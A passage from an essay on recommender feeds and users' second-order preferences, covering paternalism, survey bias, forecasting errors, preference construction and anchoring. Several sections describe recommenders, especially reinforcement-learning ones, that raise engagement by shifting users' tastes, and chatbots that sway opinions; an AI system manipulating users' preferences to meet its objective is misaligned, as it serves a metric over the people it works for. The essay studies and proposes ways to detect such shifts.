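A better reply is that many second-order preferences don't have to be reconstructed. When a user says she wants to enjoy arguments less, she is reporting a wish she actually has. The objection therefore applies much more strongly to filters that guess what she would endorse than to switches and locks. Her wish may still vary with her mood, but a platform can allow for this by acting only when she gives the same answer on several occasions. This resembles a proposal by the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel, which Infante and colleagues discuss, to respect only preferences that stay the same when irrelevant circumstances change and to leave the rest undecided.

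Sugden proposes judging arrangements by the opportunities they give people instead of looking for people's true preferences. Applying this "opportunity criterion" means respecting a person's choices without examining what lies behind them. Infante and colleagues present it as a way to address citizens, who can ask whether public decision-makers are respecting their choices, rather than to advise a benevolent planner. By this criterion, a good platform would offer calm feeds, combative feeds and tools for switching between them, without trying to discover which feed was best for each user.

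The approach works well for controls but less well for rankings. A shop can stock both cake and fruit, but a feed has to put one post first, and users seldom reach the thousandth. Extra options can also leave a user worse off, as in Anwar and colleagues' model. Sugden could reply that the model relies on a ranking of outcomes by "enrichment", which somebody has to supply. But a person who rejects all such rankings will have trouble explaining why any default order is better than another.

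Filtering could be paternalistic even if it predicted users' second-order preferences accurately. Sunstein's *Liberal AI* (2026) argues that AI-powered "choice engines" could correct people's biases and fill gaps in their information while preserving their autonomy and dignity. Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge* responds that the greatest danger of such an engine is that it works. If the only reason to let people choose is that they know best what suits them, a system that predicts this more accurately weakens the case for their freedom, even if it leaves every option open. Mill gave another reason, which doesn't depend on who knows best. He thought a person's way of arranging his life was best because it was "his own mode". Anyone who agrees with him should want users to decide for themselves what to endorse, even if a filter could predict their decisions perfectly.

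### Does learning each person's ideals remove the outside judge?

Khambatta and colleagues think personalisation solves much of this problem. Most nudges treat everyone alike, so somebody has to decide what is best for everyone. A personalised system, they argue, can instead learn what each person ideally wants and help her live better by her own definition.

They are right that nobody at the platform has to declare that lectures are better than gossip for all users. But somebody still has to write the survey question. Theirs asked how much people would "ideally" want to read an article, and "Which of these would you be glad to have read?" might produce a different ranking. Somebody also has to choose when to ask, and the snack experiment suggests that people could answer differently at breakfast and at midnight. The system in their main experiment also inferred people's ideals, so it was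 closer to guessing what users would endorse than to recording what they had said.

The platform must then decide how much the answers count. Suppose a user rates a lecture 80 for how much she would ideally like to watch it and 40 for how much she actually wants to, and rates a gossip video 30 and 70. The platform gives her ideals a weight of *a*:

Score = *a* × ideal + (1 − *a*) × actual

With *a* = 0.40, the lecture scores 56 and the gossip 54. With *a* = 0.35, the lecture scores 54 and the gossip 56. The order reverses although the user hasn't changed either answer, and the platform can't work out from her ideals which weight to use. She could have a preference about the weight itself, but the platform would have to ask her.

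A company that earns more when people watch more has a reason to prefer 0.35. Khambatta and colleagues acknowledge this conflict of interest and suggest that policymakers encourage companies to reveal what their algorithms optimise for and give users more control over it. Sunstein (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, also warns that companies could use choice engines for their own ends, and calls for legal safeguards.

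An automated test could lower the weight because people stayed longer, without anyone at the company deciding to work against the user. Graff (2025), in *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, argues that this would not excuse the company. He holds that online influence is wrong, other things being equal, if it predictably puts someone's autonomy at risk and the company could have avoided it. For Graff, being autonomous partly means acting for reasons that fit one's wider commitments. If lowering the weight brings back the gossip, it makes this harder for a user committed to learning statistics.

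### What a platform would have to do

A platform that wants to serve second-order preferences without overriding people's judgment should first get their consent. It could follow up a survey answer by asking, "You said you would like to see fewer arguments. Should we rank them lower?" A yes would turn the answer into an instruction, which the silent default lacked. Even a filter that guesses can avoid paternalism if a user knowingly asks it to surprise her with things she might come to value, because she has then requested its guesses as she might request an adviser's. A sentence buried in the terms of service wouldn't be enough, because few users would know what they had agreed to.

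She also needs to be told when the filter changes. The platform can't treat her later contentment as approval, since she might have been just as content with the opposite change. Notice is also a check on the method, because the platform should abandon a filter that works only while people don't know about it. According to Dworkin, defenders of nudging likewise reject techniques that would stop working if the people using them advocated them openly.

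Users should be able to turn the filter off easily, preferably with a single tap from the feed. Sunstein writes in *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics* that people who reject a nudge may have good reasons. A platform rarely knows enough to rule this out. The exception is a lock that the user chose for herself, because she asked for the delay. An easy exit doesn't make up for failing to tell users about the filter, because they won't look for a way to turn off a filter they don't know about.

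The platform should keep a record of each user's second-order preferences that she can read and correct. The record should separate what she said from what the system inferred, and show the question she was asked, the date, and how much weight her answer now carries. If an entry reads "wants fewer arguments (inferred from similar users)", she can delete it or replace it with "fewer insults, but keep the debates". Without the record, she can't challenge a wrong guess, and an outside auditor can't tell whether the company has reduced the weight it gives her second-order preferences.

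These requirements have a drawback, since people get tired of prompts and start agreeing without reading. A platform could limit this by asking only about changes that would noticeably alter the feed. Some people will ignore every question, and the platform still has to order their feeds somehow. For them, Sunstein's suggestion of copying what informed, active choosers select is a reasonable starting point, as long as the platform labels it as other people's choice and doesn't record it as their own.

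## When reflective preferences are a poor guide

A user can agree to a filter and check everything the platform has recorded about her wishes, yet still have asked for something that doesn't benefit her. She may not have meant her answer, or she may have been wrong about what would be good for her. These mistakes have different causes, and fixing one may not fix the other.

### Answers given to look good

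Social desirability bias is the tendency to give answers we expect other people to approve of. If an app asks a user whether she would ideally like more statistics and less gossip, she can tell which answer sounds better. She may say yes without wanting the change, and a feed built on her answer will serve a preference she doesn't have.

When researchers can check what people say, they sometimes find a large bias. For a 1993 paper, the sociologists Kirk Hadaway, Penny Long Marler and Mark Chaves counted attendance at American churches and put it at about half what people told pollsters. Researchers can't count wishes this way, so they have to ask questions that give people less reason to flatter themselves.

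Kim and colleagues tried to identify young Americans who wanted better news than they clicked on. They recorded what each volunteer did in one minute with a mock feed of eight real Facebook posts. They then showed her eight new posts of the same kinds and had her divide ten coins among them according to how much similar content she would want in her ideal feed. They classed news as low quality if it came from a conspiracy page, a highly partisan page, or an untrustworthy outlet, meaning one that NewsGuard scored below 60 out of 100. A volunteer counted as wanting better news than she clicked on if she engaged with low-quality news but gave that category no more than one coin.

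Of the 38 people who took this test, 34 showed a gap, but a single click in a hurried minute could apparently produce one. All 38 came from a website for paid studies. The 20 people in the final sample gave significantly more coins to high-quality sources, but their clicks showed no such preference.

In the interviews that followed, each participant chose one of three fictional people: a liberal activist aged 24, an undecided 18-year-old or a conservative aged 21. The participant said what values should guide that person's feed, then ranked or threw out 15 posts. The resulting feeds were about two thirds of a standard deviation less similar to a feed ranked by engagement than random selections of the same posts were.

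Participants choosing for an invented person have one less reason to pretend, because they don't have to admit their own tastes, such as a love of gossip. But they may still want to look like responsible editors to the interviewer, who is listening as they think aloud. The interview script also told the interviewer to discuss values "such as relevance, diversity, trustworthiness, educational value" before any ranking began. Participants then talked most about balance and trustworthiness, and it is hard to know how much the script influenced this.

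The task also has people choose for someone else, and they can think that an undecided 18-year-old should read both sides without wishing they did so themselves. Two participants imagined they were running the company and chose posts that would keep people on the site, so the answers depended partly on the role people thought they were playing. Another two wanted a trustworthy feed but couldn't tell which sources to trust, and answering honestly wouldn't have solved that problem. Kim and colleagues point out that people's coin allocations resembled their feeds for the invented person more than they resembled the engagement feed. This could mean that both measures captured what people value, or that people had the same idea of a respectable answer both times.

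### Wrong forecasts

A user can sincerely want something that she won't like when she gets it. The psychologists Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson named this problem in *Miswanting* (2000). Pacific Standard's *There's a Name for Why We So Often Fail to Predict* quotes Gilbert as saying that much unhappiness has "more to do with not wanting what we like" than with failing to get what we want.

One well-studied cause is the impact bias, in which people overestimate how strongly and for how long an event will affect their feelings. Wilson and Gilbert (2005) trace it partly to focalism, the tendency to imagine an event on its own and overestimate how much one will think about it later. Someone who asks for a feed of statistics lectures may picture herself understanding the news and impressing her manager, but not sitting through a lecture on variance when she has a cold. If she gets the feed,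 it may change her life much less than she expected.

People also confuse a change with the condition that follows it. Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting* (2025) gives the example of guessing how happy a blind person is, where people tend to imagine going blind rather than being blind. A user deciding whether to give up quarrels may likewise imagine the first dull evening without them rather than the fifth month, which could lead her to ask for too little change.

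Most of this research is about feelings, so it applies most directly to wishes based on a forecast of enjoyment. If a user wants to care about statistics because she thinks informed citizens should, she isn't predicting that she will enjoy them. Clicks also depend on forecasts, since a user who taps on a thumbnail expects to like the video, and she finds out within a minute whether she was right. But if she asks a filter to hide gossip for a year, she may never learn what she would have thought of it.

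### Serious films that stay on the shelf

Answers can change even when people are sincere and the facts stay the same. Some changes come from mood. One of Kim and colleagues' participants said people might feel liberal on some days and "other days something else". Other changes are more regular and depend on whether the person is choosing for now or for later. In a 1999 laboratory experiment by Daniel Read, George Loewenstein and Shobana Kalyanaraman, people picked highbrow films more often to watch later than to watch immediately.

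Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman (2009), in *Highbrow Films Gather Dust*, looked for this pattern in the records of Quickflix, an Australian company that rented DVDs by post. Customers listed the films they wanted and kept up to three at a time, with no late fees. The data covered 101,545 rentals by 4,474 customers over four months in 2006. To separate serious films from tempting ones, the researchers asked 145 American volunteers to rate films as something one "should" watch, for its long-term benefits, and as something one would "want" to watch. They used the ratings of 500 films to estimate scores for all 17,258 in Quickflix's database.

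Customers kept the "should" films longer. The model predicts that the same customer would keep *Kokoda Frontline*, a wartime documentary, 17% (about a day and a half) longer than *Alien vs. Predator*. The researchers also examined 11,964 pairs of films that a customer had rented one after the other. Customers returned the pair in reverse order 13.3% of the time when the first film was the more serious one, compared with 11.3% when it was the less serious one. Adjusting for differences between customers and in the films' lengths reduced the gap to 1.3 percentage points.

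These effects are small. When the researchers analysed customers separately, only about 55% tended to keep serious films longer, so designers would often be wrong to assume that a user puts off what she says she ought to watch. The scores also came from strangers, and some of the Australian customers surely rent war documentaries because they enjoy them.

Milkman and colleagues attribute the pattern to present bias, which on most accounts is a form of weakness of will. On this explanation, the customer really wants to see the documentary, but on Saturday night she gives in and watches the film about aliens. The same records would fit a customer who merely wants to be seen as a lover of serious films, even if only by herself. Renting the documentary is enough to satisfy that desire, so she doesn't need to watch it. This differs from a second-order preference for serious films, because she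 would be satisfied if she falsely believed that she loved them.

In the study, customers who had made more rentals delayed serious films less, although they didn't rent fewer of them. That looks like people learning to do what they had meant to do. But the records show when a film came back, not whether anyone watched it, and a customer who cared only about her image could also learn to send films back sooner. In a separate survey, 121 people explained why they had once returned such a pair out of order. Of these, 64.5% said the tempting film had appealed more at the time, and 31.4% said they were saving the serious one for the right mood. The survey offered only three explanations, and "I never much wanted to watch it" wasn't one of them.

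Better evidence would come from changing what the customer gains by renting the film:

| Test | If her will is weak | If she wants the image |
|---|---|---|
| Ask her a month after she has watched it | She is glad and wants more like it | She is glad mainly to have it on her list |
| Offer to lock everything else on Saturday night | She is tempted to accept | She finds a reason to refuse |
| Stop keeping any list of what she has chosen | She goes on choosing serious films | She chooses fewer |

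None of these tests is decisive. Many people will have both motives, and someone might accept the lock because she wants to think of herself as disciplined. Still, a platform that ran all three tests would know much more about a user's motives than one that had only a long list of saved lectures.

### Self-denial that people come to regret

People can regret resisting temptation, but much of the case for reflective preferences assumes that they regret giving in to it. Marketing researchers call excessive farsightedness "hyperopia", the medical term for long sight. A hyperopic user keeps asking for lectures and hiding the comic clips her friends send, because each time the lecture seems the responsible choice.

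*Repenting Hyperopia* (Kivetz and Keinan, 2006) argues that regret over such choices grows with time. In a study reported in a working version of the paper, Keinan and Kivetz asked 63 travellers and park visitors about a time when they had chosen between work and pleasure. Among people who had chosen work, average regret on a seven-point scale was 2.0 if they had made the choice last week and 3.4 if they had made it at least five years ago. Among those who had chosen pleasure, it was 2.2 for last week's choices and 1.4 for the older ones. Their explanation is that guilt about indulgence fades, while the feeling of having missed out lasts or gets stronger.

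Students showed a similar pattern when they thought about their winter holidays. Those thinking about the holiday that had ended a week earlier mostly wished they had studied, worked or saved more, while those thinking about the previous year's wished they had enjoyed themselves, travelled and spent more. Twenty-four alumni looking back 40 years regretted having had too much self-control more strongly than either group of students did.

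These studies compared different people remembering different events, and a choice that someone still remembers after five years is probably not typical. The later view isn't necessarily correct either. An alumnus may have forgotten how badly he needed the grades, or may take for granted the career they led to. He probably missed parties and trips, which leave memories, whereas few people are likely to regret later in life that they didn't watch more short clips. The findings are a good reason not to let a filter remove everything enjoyable, especially where friends are involved, but a weak reason to allow an unwanted hour of scrolling.

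Reflective preferences can also depend on how far ahead people look, which creates a problem for survey design. Keinan and Kivetz report that people who thought about how they would feel soon afterwards leaned towards virtuous choices, while those who thought about the distant future leaned towards indulgence. A platform that asks "Will you be glad tomorrow that you watched this?" could therefore produce a more studious feed than one that asks about ten years from now. Researchers don't agree on which view should count. Vosgerau, Scopelliti and Huh (2019) cite Loewenstein's argument that self-control problems can come from being too farsighted as well as too shortsighted.

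### Ideals fitted to pressure or to few options

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster describes adaptive preference formation, in which people stop wanting what they can't have through a process they neither choose nor notice. The title comes from the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster distinguishes adaptive preference formation from deliberately training oneself to be content with what is possible, which he thinks can be reasonable.

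A user who left school at 16 may say that lectures aren't for people like her and that she has no wish to enjoy them. She is sincere and may hold this view for years, so asking again next month won't expose the error. Pressure from others can have the opposite effect. A man whose friends all listen to business podcasts may wish he loved them too, even though nothing in his own life gives him a reason to.

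Elster's argument is philosophical and doesn't estimate how many preferences are like the fox's, but he offers a useful test. A preference that only adjusts to narrow options tends to reverse when the options widen, whereas one that comes from experience usually doesn't. A platform could offer the early school-leaver a free beginner's course for two weeks, then ask her again. If she tries it and still prefers the clips, her answer deserves more weight than before. The man could answer in private, after the app has hidden his friends' listening for a month.

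### Huckleberry Finn's conscience

Even a person who reflects without making any of these errors might be wrong to side with her judgment against her inclinations. The philosopher Nomy Arpaly uses Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn to argue that the inclination is sometimes better than the judgment.

Huck is helping Jim escape from slavery. He has grown up believing that this is stealing from Jim's owner, and when he thinks it over, he concludes that he ought to turn Jim in. But when he meets two armed men looking for runaways, he can't do it. He lies to protect Jim and despises himself for being too weak to do right.

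Arpaly argues in *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003) that Huck deserves credit for not handing Jim over. During their journey he has come to see Jim as a person like himself, and his reluctance is a response to that, even though he couldn't offer it as a reason. His considered judgment leaves out Jim's personhood, the most important fact about the situation. On a natural reading, Huck also has a second-order volition to be moved by his conscience, so an adviser who served his second-order preferences would have helped him hand Jim over.

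Huck's mistake is about morality, but Arpaly has a similar example about a person's own good. Emily believes that she should finish a doctorate in chemistry, but she grows restless and unhappy as she works on it. The programme doesn't suit her talents, and she has little in common with the people who thrive there. She hasn't put these facts together, so she thinks her wish to leave is irrational, though it is a response to good reasons.

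A feed could easily have a user like Emily. Suppose a woman in a strict religious community keeps reading arguments between people who have left it and people who have stayed. She has learned that such curiosity is a vice. After calmly thinking it over several times, she asks for fewer arguments and wishes she didn't enjoy them. Her request would pass most of the checks a careful platform would run. But she is using the arguments to work out, without admitting it to herself, whether she wants to stay, so granting her request would take away something that is good for her.

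This objection goes further than Watson's question about why a second-order desire should have special authority, because it gives a case in which the endorsed desire is the worse one to follow. It doesn't show that such cases are common. The urge to watch another clip at one in the morning is rarely a response to a good reason the user has overlooked. Someone working through a real question would probably read to the end, follow links and return to the same subject, while a compulsive reader would skip from quarrel to quarrel. A platform could look for that difference, although many compulsive readers also read to the end.

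### Comparing the errors

The usual reply to these criticisms is that clicks mislead too. This is a good reply, since an imperfect guide can still be the best one available, but it is incomplete. A designer also needs to know whether reflective preferences or clicks produce larger errors, and whether the two kinds of error are independent.

Suppose a platform estimates how worthwhile each post is for a user on a 100-point scale. Estimates based on her clicks are typically off by 20 points, and those based on her survey answers by 15. (These are invented standard deviations, and neither estimate is too high or too low on average.) If the platform gives the survey a weight of *w* and clicks the rest, then the typical error of the mixture is:

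√(*w*² × 15² + (1 − *w*)² × 20² + 2*w*(1 − *w*) × *r* × 15 × 20)

Here *r* is the correlation between the two errors. If the errors are unrelated, *r* is 0, the best value of *w* is 0.64, and the typical error falls to 12, lower than with either source alone. If *r* is 0.75, the best value of *w* is 1, so the platform should ignore the clicks. An even mixture would then be off by about 16.4 points, which is worse than using only the survey. In general, giving some weight to the less accurate source helps only if *r* is smaller than the smaller error divided by the larger one, which here is 15/20, or 0.75.

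Errors can also be systematic, and collecting more data of the same kind won't remove them. If clicks overstate the value of gossip to a user by ten points and survey answers understate it by ten, weighting the two equally cancels the errors. Such opposite errors may be fairly common, since impulse probably inflates the value of gossip in click data, and the wish to look good deflates it in surveys.

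Two sources can share a cause of error, depending on how and when each is collected. A "like" that friends can see is open to the same social pressure as a survey answer, so private viewing time complements the survey better. If the survey appears right after a furious quarrel, the user will answer in the same mood that produced her last ten clicks. Showing it on Sunday morning instead avoids this problem.

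The real errors are much harder to measure than the invented ones make it seem. A platform would need to check both sources against something that neither determines, such as what a user has learned. Until it has that evidence, it has no good reason to trust either source completely.

Averaging is also a poor response when what a user asks for and what she reads differ greatly and for a long time. If the woman in the religious community asks for fewer arguments but reads every one to the end, a compromise would show her about half of them, which suits neither her judgment nor her need. The platform could instead tell her, "You often finish these threads and come back to them. Do you still want us to hide them?" She might say yes, and the platform should then hide them, but she would have made the decision knowing something about herself that she may not have considered.

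Combining clicks with survey answers won't help someone when both are wrong for the same reason. If a feed has never shown the early school-leaver a lecture she could follow, she won't click on lectures or ask for them, and the platform will take this agreement as confirmation that she doesn't want them.

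## When the system shapes the preferences it serves

When a platform asks the early school-leaver what she wants, her answer partly reflects the platform's own earlier choices. The survey can influence her too, because people sometimes work out what they want only when asked.

### Preferences that form when someone asks

Psychologists call this preference construction. Slovic (1995) introduces the idea in *The Construction of Preference* with a joke about three baseball umpires. The first calls pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says they are nothing until he calls them. Slovic thinks the research mostly supports the third umpire.

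Some of the best evidence comes from an experiment that he and Sarah Lichtenstein ran on the floor of a Las Vegas casino. Gamblers considered pairs of bets, such as these:

- 11 chances in 12 of winning 12 chips, and 1 in 12 of losing 24
- 2 chances in 12 of winning 79 chips, and 10 in 12 of losing 5

Both bets are worth 9 chips on average. When people chose between them, they split about evenly. When they later named the lowest price they would accept for each bet, about 88% set a higher price on the one with the large prize. So did 87% of those who had chosen the other bet. Naming a price seems to draw attention to the amounts of money, while choosing draws attention to the odds.

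The economists David Grether and Charles Plott listed 13 possible flaws in the psychologists' work and designed experiments to remove them, but people still reversed their preferences. Later researchers eliminated the reversals in markets where people made the same decisions repeatedly, got feedback and paid heavily for being inconsistent. None of these conditions is present when a user answers a survey about her feed.

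Slovic also describes a study closer to the choice between lectures and gossip. People tended to choose cleaner air over a better computer, but they put a higher cash value on the computer, and 41% reversed their preference in this way. The researchers' explanation is that choosing makes people look for reasons, and the reasons for wanting clean air are nobler. If an app asks a user, "What would you ideally like to see, lectures or gossip?", she can find better reasons for choosing lectures. Gossip might do better if the app asks how many minutes of the next hour she would give to each.

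She may have had no preference to report, whereas someone who answers to look good has a preference and misreports it. Slovic limits the claim to decisions that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar. Someone who has regretted her online arguments for years probably has a settled wish about them, while someone who has never thought about hers may form one when asked.

### Defending a choice one didn't make

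People can also adopt a preference because they believe they have already expressed it. In 2005 the psychologists Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women and asked which face was more attractive. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* describes how the experimenter sometimes handed back the chosen photograph and asked for an explanation, and sometimes secretly handed back the rejected one. Participants noticed only about 13% of the swaps at the time, and at most about a quarter when suspicions they mentioned later are included. Many explained why they had preferred a face they had just rejected. According to *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness*, the reasons people gave for swapped choices did not differ significantly from their reasons for real ones in certainty, detail or emotion.

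Hall and Johansson later repeated the trick with jam and tea in a supermarket. In further experiments by the same group, people who had accepted a swapped face were more likely to choose that face when they saw the pair again. This makes it less likely that people in these studies were just being polite or hadn't cared much.

People seem to like an option more when they believe they chose it themselves. *I Choose, Therefore I Like* describes an experiment in which people were asked to choose between options they couldn't actually see. They later gave higher ratings to the options they had supposedly chosen, but not when they thought a computer had done the choosing. In older studies, people made real choices, which also reveal tastes that the first ratings measured badly, so liking can appear to rise after a choice when nothing has changed. *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice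 Paradigm* discusses this problem, which the experiment with unseen options avoids.

This affects the record of second-order preferences that a careful platform would keep. Suppose a user skipped a question about arguments, but a software error makes the app tell her, "You said you'd like to see fewer arguments." She may agree and give a reason, and the false entry could become true. The effect may be weaker on a phone, since *Magic on the Menu* notes that the trick with faces works better with a live experimenter than on a screen. Still, the platform should sometimes ask her again without showing the recorded answer.

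### Ratings that follow the prediction

Recommenders display predictions as well as past answers. *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2013) reports three laboratory experiments on the ratings a system shows people before they give their own. In two of them, participants rated television programmes immediately after watching. The displayed rating acted as an anchor, pulling their own ratings towards it. The pull increased in proportion to how far the researchers had shifted the displayed rating, and it depended on how reliable people thought the recommender was. That suggests they treated the rating as information about the programme rather than just repeating a number.

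Suppose that each extra star in a filter's displayed prediction adds 0.3 stars to a viewer's rating (an invented figure). A viewer who would have given a programme three stars sees a prediction of four and gives it 3.3. The filter's error then appears to be 0.7 stars instead of 1, although its prediction is no better. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues point out in *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases* that such distorted ratings go back into the system as evidence about the viewer.

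Correcting such ratings afterwards doesn't work well. *De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems* tested an algorithm that adjusted them and found it very problematic, probably because the anchor's effect differs between people and between items. Avoiding the anchor when collecting the rating is safer. For questions about ideals, the app shouldn't label a lecture "a 90% match for your goals" before asking a user whether she would ideally watch it. Nor should it use a slider that starts at the current share to ask how much of her feed should be educational.

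### How a filter can succeed by changing the standard

These findings lead to an argument against judging a filter by whether its users endorse it:

1. A filter succeeds if it shows people what they endorse.
2. The filter influences what they endorse.
3. So it can succeed by changing what they endorse, without changing what it shows them.
4. So its success doesn't establish that it served the preferences they started with.

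Suppose a user wants 60% of her feed to be educational and gets 30%. The platform measures the gap between the two figures and tries to close it. It could do so in any of these ways:

| What changes | Educational share of her feed | Share she says she wants | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 30% | 60% | 30 points |
| Only the feed | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| Both, but mostly the feed | 50% | 50% | 0 |
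| Both, but mostly her wishes | 40% | 40% | 0 |
| Only her wishes | 30% | 30% | 0 |

If the platform tracks only the gap, all four outcomes look equally successful. It would have to keep her original answer to tell them apart.

A recommender system can shape its users' preferences without anyone intending it to. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath, 2025) analyses a mathematical model in which people's tastes drift towards whatever the system recommends, while the system treats those tastes as fixed. Under some conditions, the system still correctly learns users' current tastes, which it has helped to produce. The more it favours items it predicts will do well over trying new ones, the more it can polarise people's tastes.

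The argument is weakest on the size of the influence in premise 2. In the field trials on X, re-ranking the feed changed people's feelings about the opposing party only slightly. Language models can also change people's views. Maurice Jakesch and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Those whose writing assistant favoured one side argued for that side more often, and their answers in a later survey moved the same way. In experiments with nearly 77,000 people in Britain, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) found that talking to chatbots shifted opinions on political issues. These results are a reason to be cautious about using a language model to interview users and help them describe the feed they want. But they concern opinions on public questions, and there is little direct evidence on how far a feed or a chatbot can change what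 people wish they wanted.

### Implanted values

Even a large influence on someone's preferences would not matter under a theory based only on what they endorse now. Alfred Mele made the best-known case against such theories in *Autonomous Agents* (1995). Ann, a philosopher, works extremely hard because, having thought about her life, she values philosophy above almost everything else. Her colleague Beth is just as talented but cares more about other things. Their dean wants more work from Beth, so he hires brainwashers who give her Ann's values overnight, without her knowledge. When Beth reflects on her new values, she endorses them completely.

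Mele concludes that Ann is autonomous in living by these values and Beth is not. Since the two now have the same values and the same attitudes towards them, the difference must be in how they acquired them. Frankfurt held that if a person identifies with the desires that move her, it doesn't matter what caused her to do so, and on his view Beth's will is therefore as much her own as Ann's.

Beth's autonomy and her wellbeing are separate questions. A simple desire theory implies that Beth benefits when she satisfies her new desires, and that she might even be better off than before if they are stronger or easier to satisfy. Someone who thinks the dean has harmed her could point to the desires she lost, or add a condition to the theory about how desires are formed. Under such a condition, a filter's designer can't determine whether users are better off just by surveying what they currently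 endorse.

Feeds are much less powerful than Mele's brainwashers. Users can stop watching, and most of the influence comes from videos that they can think about and reject. Parents and teachers influence people's values too, so influence alone can't be the problem. Mele objects to processes that bypass a person's ability to assess her values and leave her with values she can't give up in practice.

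A feed could partly bypass a user's judgment without brainwashing her. If she asked for 60% lectures and it showed her a month of the dullest ones available, she might sincerely decide that 30% was plenty. She would have drawn a reasonable conclusion from a misleading sample. If the feed had shown her good lectures and she had chosen 30% because she was tired in the evenings, there would be much less to object to.

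### Estimating what a recommender does to preferences

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) propose that designers predict how a recommender will change users' preferences before they release it. They worry most about systems that use reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to maximise its total reward over many steps. Some tastes are easier to satisfy than others, so a system that maximises long-run engagement has an incentive to move people towards the easier ones.

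The researchers use records of what people saw and chose to train a model that estimates each person's preferences at the next step. Nobody can observe preferences directly, so they assume a rule linking preferences to choices and train the model until its estimates, combined with the rule, predict the choices people made. To test a new recommender, they let it pick a list of items, simulate the person's choice, add that choice to the person's history and estimate the preferences again. They repeat this many times to forecast how the person's preferences would develop.

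The forecast doesn't show which changes are bad, so Carroll and colleagues compare it with two baselines. One is the person's initial preferences. The other is how her preferences would have developed if a recommender had shown her random items, which they call her "natural" shift. They then ask how much someone with the baseline preferences would have valued the items she chose. If she loves everything in her feed but her earlier self would have found it worthless, the recommender needs investigating.

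They tested this on simulated people whose tastes tend to drift towards whatever would be convenient, given what they expect to see. One recommender maximised engagement at each step, and another used reinforcement learning to maximise it over time. The researchers then trained a third, also with reinforcement learning, to score well by the two baselines as well as on engagement:

| Recommender | Value by current preferences | Value by initial preferences | Value by "natural" preferences |
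|---|---|---|---|
| Step by step | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-run engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-run, with both baselines | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-run recommender is clearly the best by the first column but the worst by the other two, because it moved people to tastes that their earlier selves would not have recognised. The step-by-step recommender moved people in the same direction, though less strongly, so a system can shift preferences without planning ahead. Counting the baselines prevented most of this shift, but engagement was about 30% lower than with the long-run recommender, which a company might consider a large loss.

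The researchers calculated these figures knowing exactly how the simulated people's tastes changed. A platform would have to rely on its trained model instead. When Carroll and colleagues did so, the model ranked the recommenders correctly but overestimated the one that ignored the baselines, giving it a total of 7.17 across the three measures when the true total was 3.36.

The researchers designed the simulation so that a long-run recommender would gain by shifting users' tastes, and they say this will not be true of every real setting. The results therefore show that the method can detect a shift when there is one, but not how often platforms cause them. The paper's "preferences" are also closer to momentary inclinations, so the model cannot represent a user's wish to prefer lectures. A platform could instead track survey answers about users' ideals, but it would need months or years of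 records, collected without anchors.

The word "natural" is also too strong, because a random feed consists of whatever people upload, and they upload what they expect the existing recommender to reward. Carroll and colleagues offer the random feed as an approximation to having no recommender, and as one of several changes that are probably safe. They accept that their method will sometimes penalise a harmless recommender.

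### When shaping is welcome

It could also penalise a recommender for doing what a user asked. Someone who prefers gossip but wishes she preferred lectures doesn't want a feed that keeps her tastes where they are. In *Aspiration* (2018), the philosopher Agnes Callard describes people in this position, such as a student who takes a music class to appreciate music she doesn't yet enjoy. The student can't fully explain why the music is worth her time, because the class is supposed to teach her that. Her reasons are provisional, and she expects to understand them better as she learns.

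A feed could help such a person by introducing lectures gradually. She would end up endorsing values she didn't have before, as Beth did, but unlike Beth she would have chosen the direction, done the watching and been able to give up at any point. If all went well, she could also explain what she saw in statistics that she had missed earlier.

Other people change in ways they never aimed for. Brown's main example is Hao, a fictional bisexual man in his forties who has been with his wife since his early twenties and whose attraction to men has faded into the background of his life. He notices that his feed contains a lot of posts for LGBTQ+ people, concludes that he behaves like a member of that community, and begins to want to explore this side of himself. In a similar real case, streaming recommendations led the journalist Ellie House to realise that she was bisexual. In both cases the recommendations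 influenced or helped to create a second-order preference, and Brown thinks this made Hao and House more authentic.

The philosopher Casey Doyle has argued that people who defer to an algorithm about their own minds stop making up their minds for themselves. Brown replies that Hao and House didn't defer to the recommendations but took them as a prompt to ask themselves a question that no recommender could answer for them.

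Brown's third case shows how this can go wrong. Farah grew up in a conservative Muslim family and now thinks of herself as a progressive Muslim. Her feed fills with posts aimed at conservative Muslim women. She infers that she must behave like one, so she sees less of her relatives. But suppose the system chose those posts only because she lives in Whitechapel, a part of London with a large Muslim population. Then Farah has changed her life to overcome a trait she may not have. Hao could be making the same mistake if he lives in the Castro, a neighbourhood of San Francisco where many LGBTQ+ people live.

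Brown therefore wants recommenders to give explanations detailed enough to be useful. Telling Hao that "users like you" enjoyed a post is worthless unless he learns whether "like you" refers to his behaviour or his address. Such explanations are technically difficult to produce for the most complex systems.

Brown also sees a conflict between control and self-discovery, since House would probably never have requested the playlists that made her think. His remedy is to point out a pattern in the user's behavior and ask whether she wants more, which is better than silently changing the feed. But the research on anchoring is a reason to word this carefully. If the system tells her that she often engages with posts popular in a certain community, it suggests a description of who she is along with the choice. "You've finished most of the videos about this subject" would describe what she did and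 leave the interpretation to her.

### Telling acceptable influence from unacceptable

A platform could start by measuring how much it influences people. It could take users who want 60% of their feed to be educational, randomly assign half of them to the filter and give the rest a chronological feed. Suppose that six months later the first group wants 42% and the second 55%. The first group's preference has fallen by 18 points and the second's by 5, so the filter caused a drop of 13 points relative to the chronological feed, which isn't neutral because it favours people who post constantly. The comparison doesn't show whether this drop is a loss, since the filter may have worn people down or shown them that 42% was as much as they could take in.

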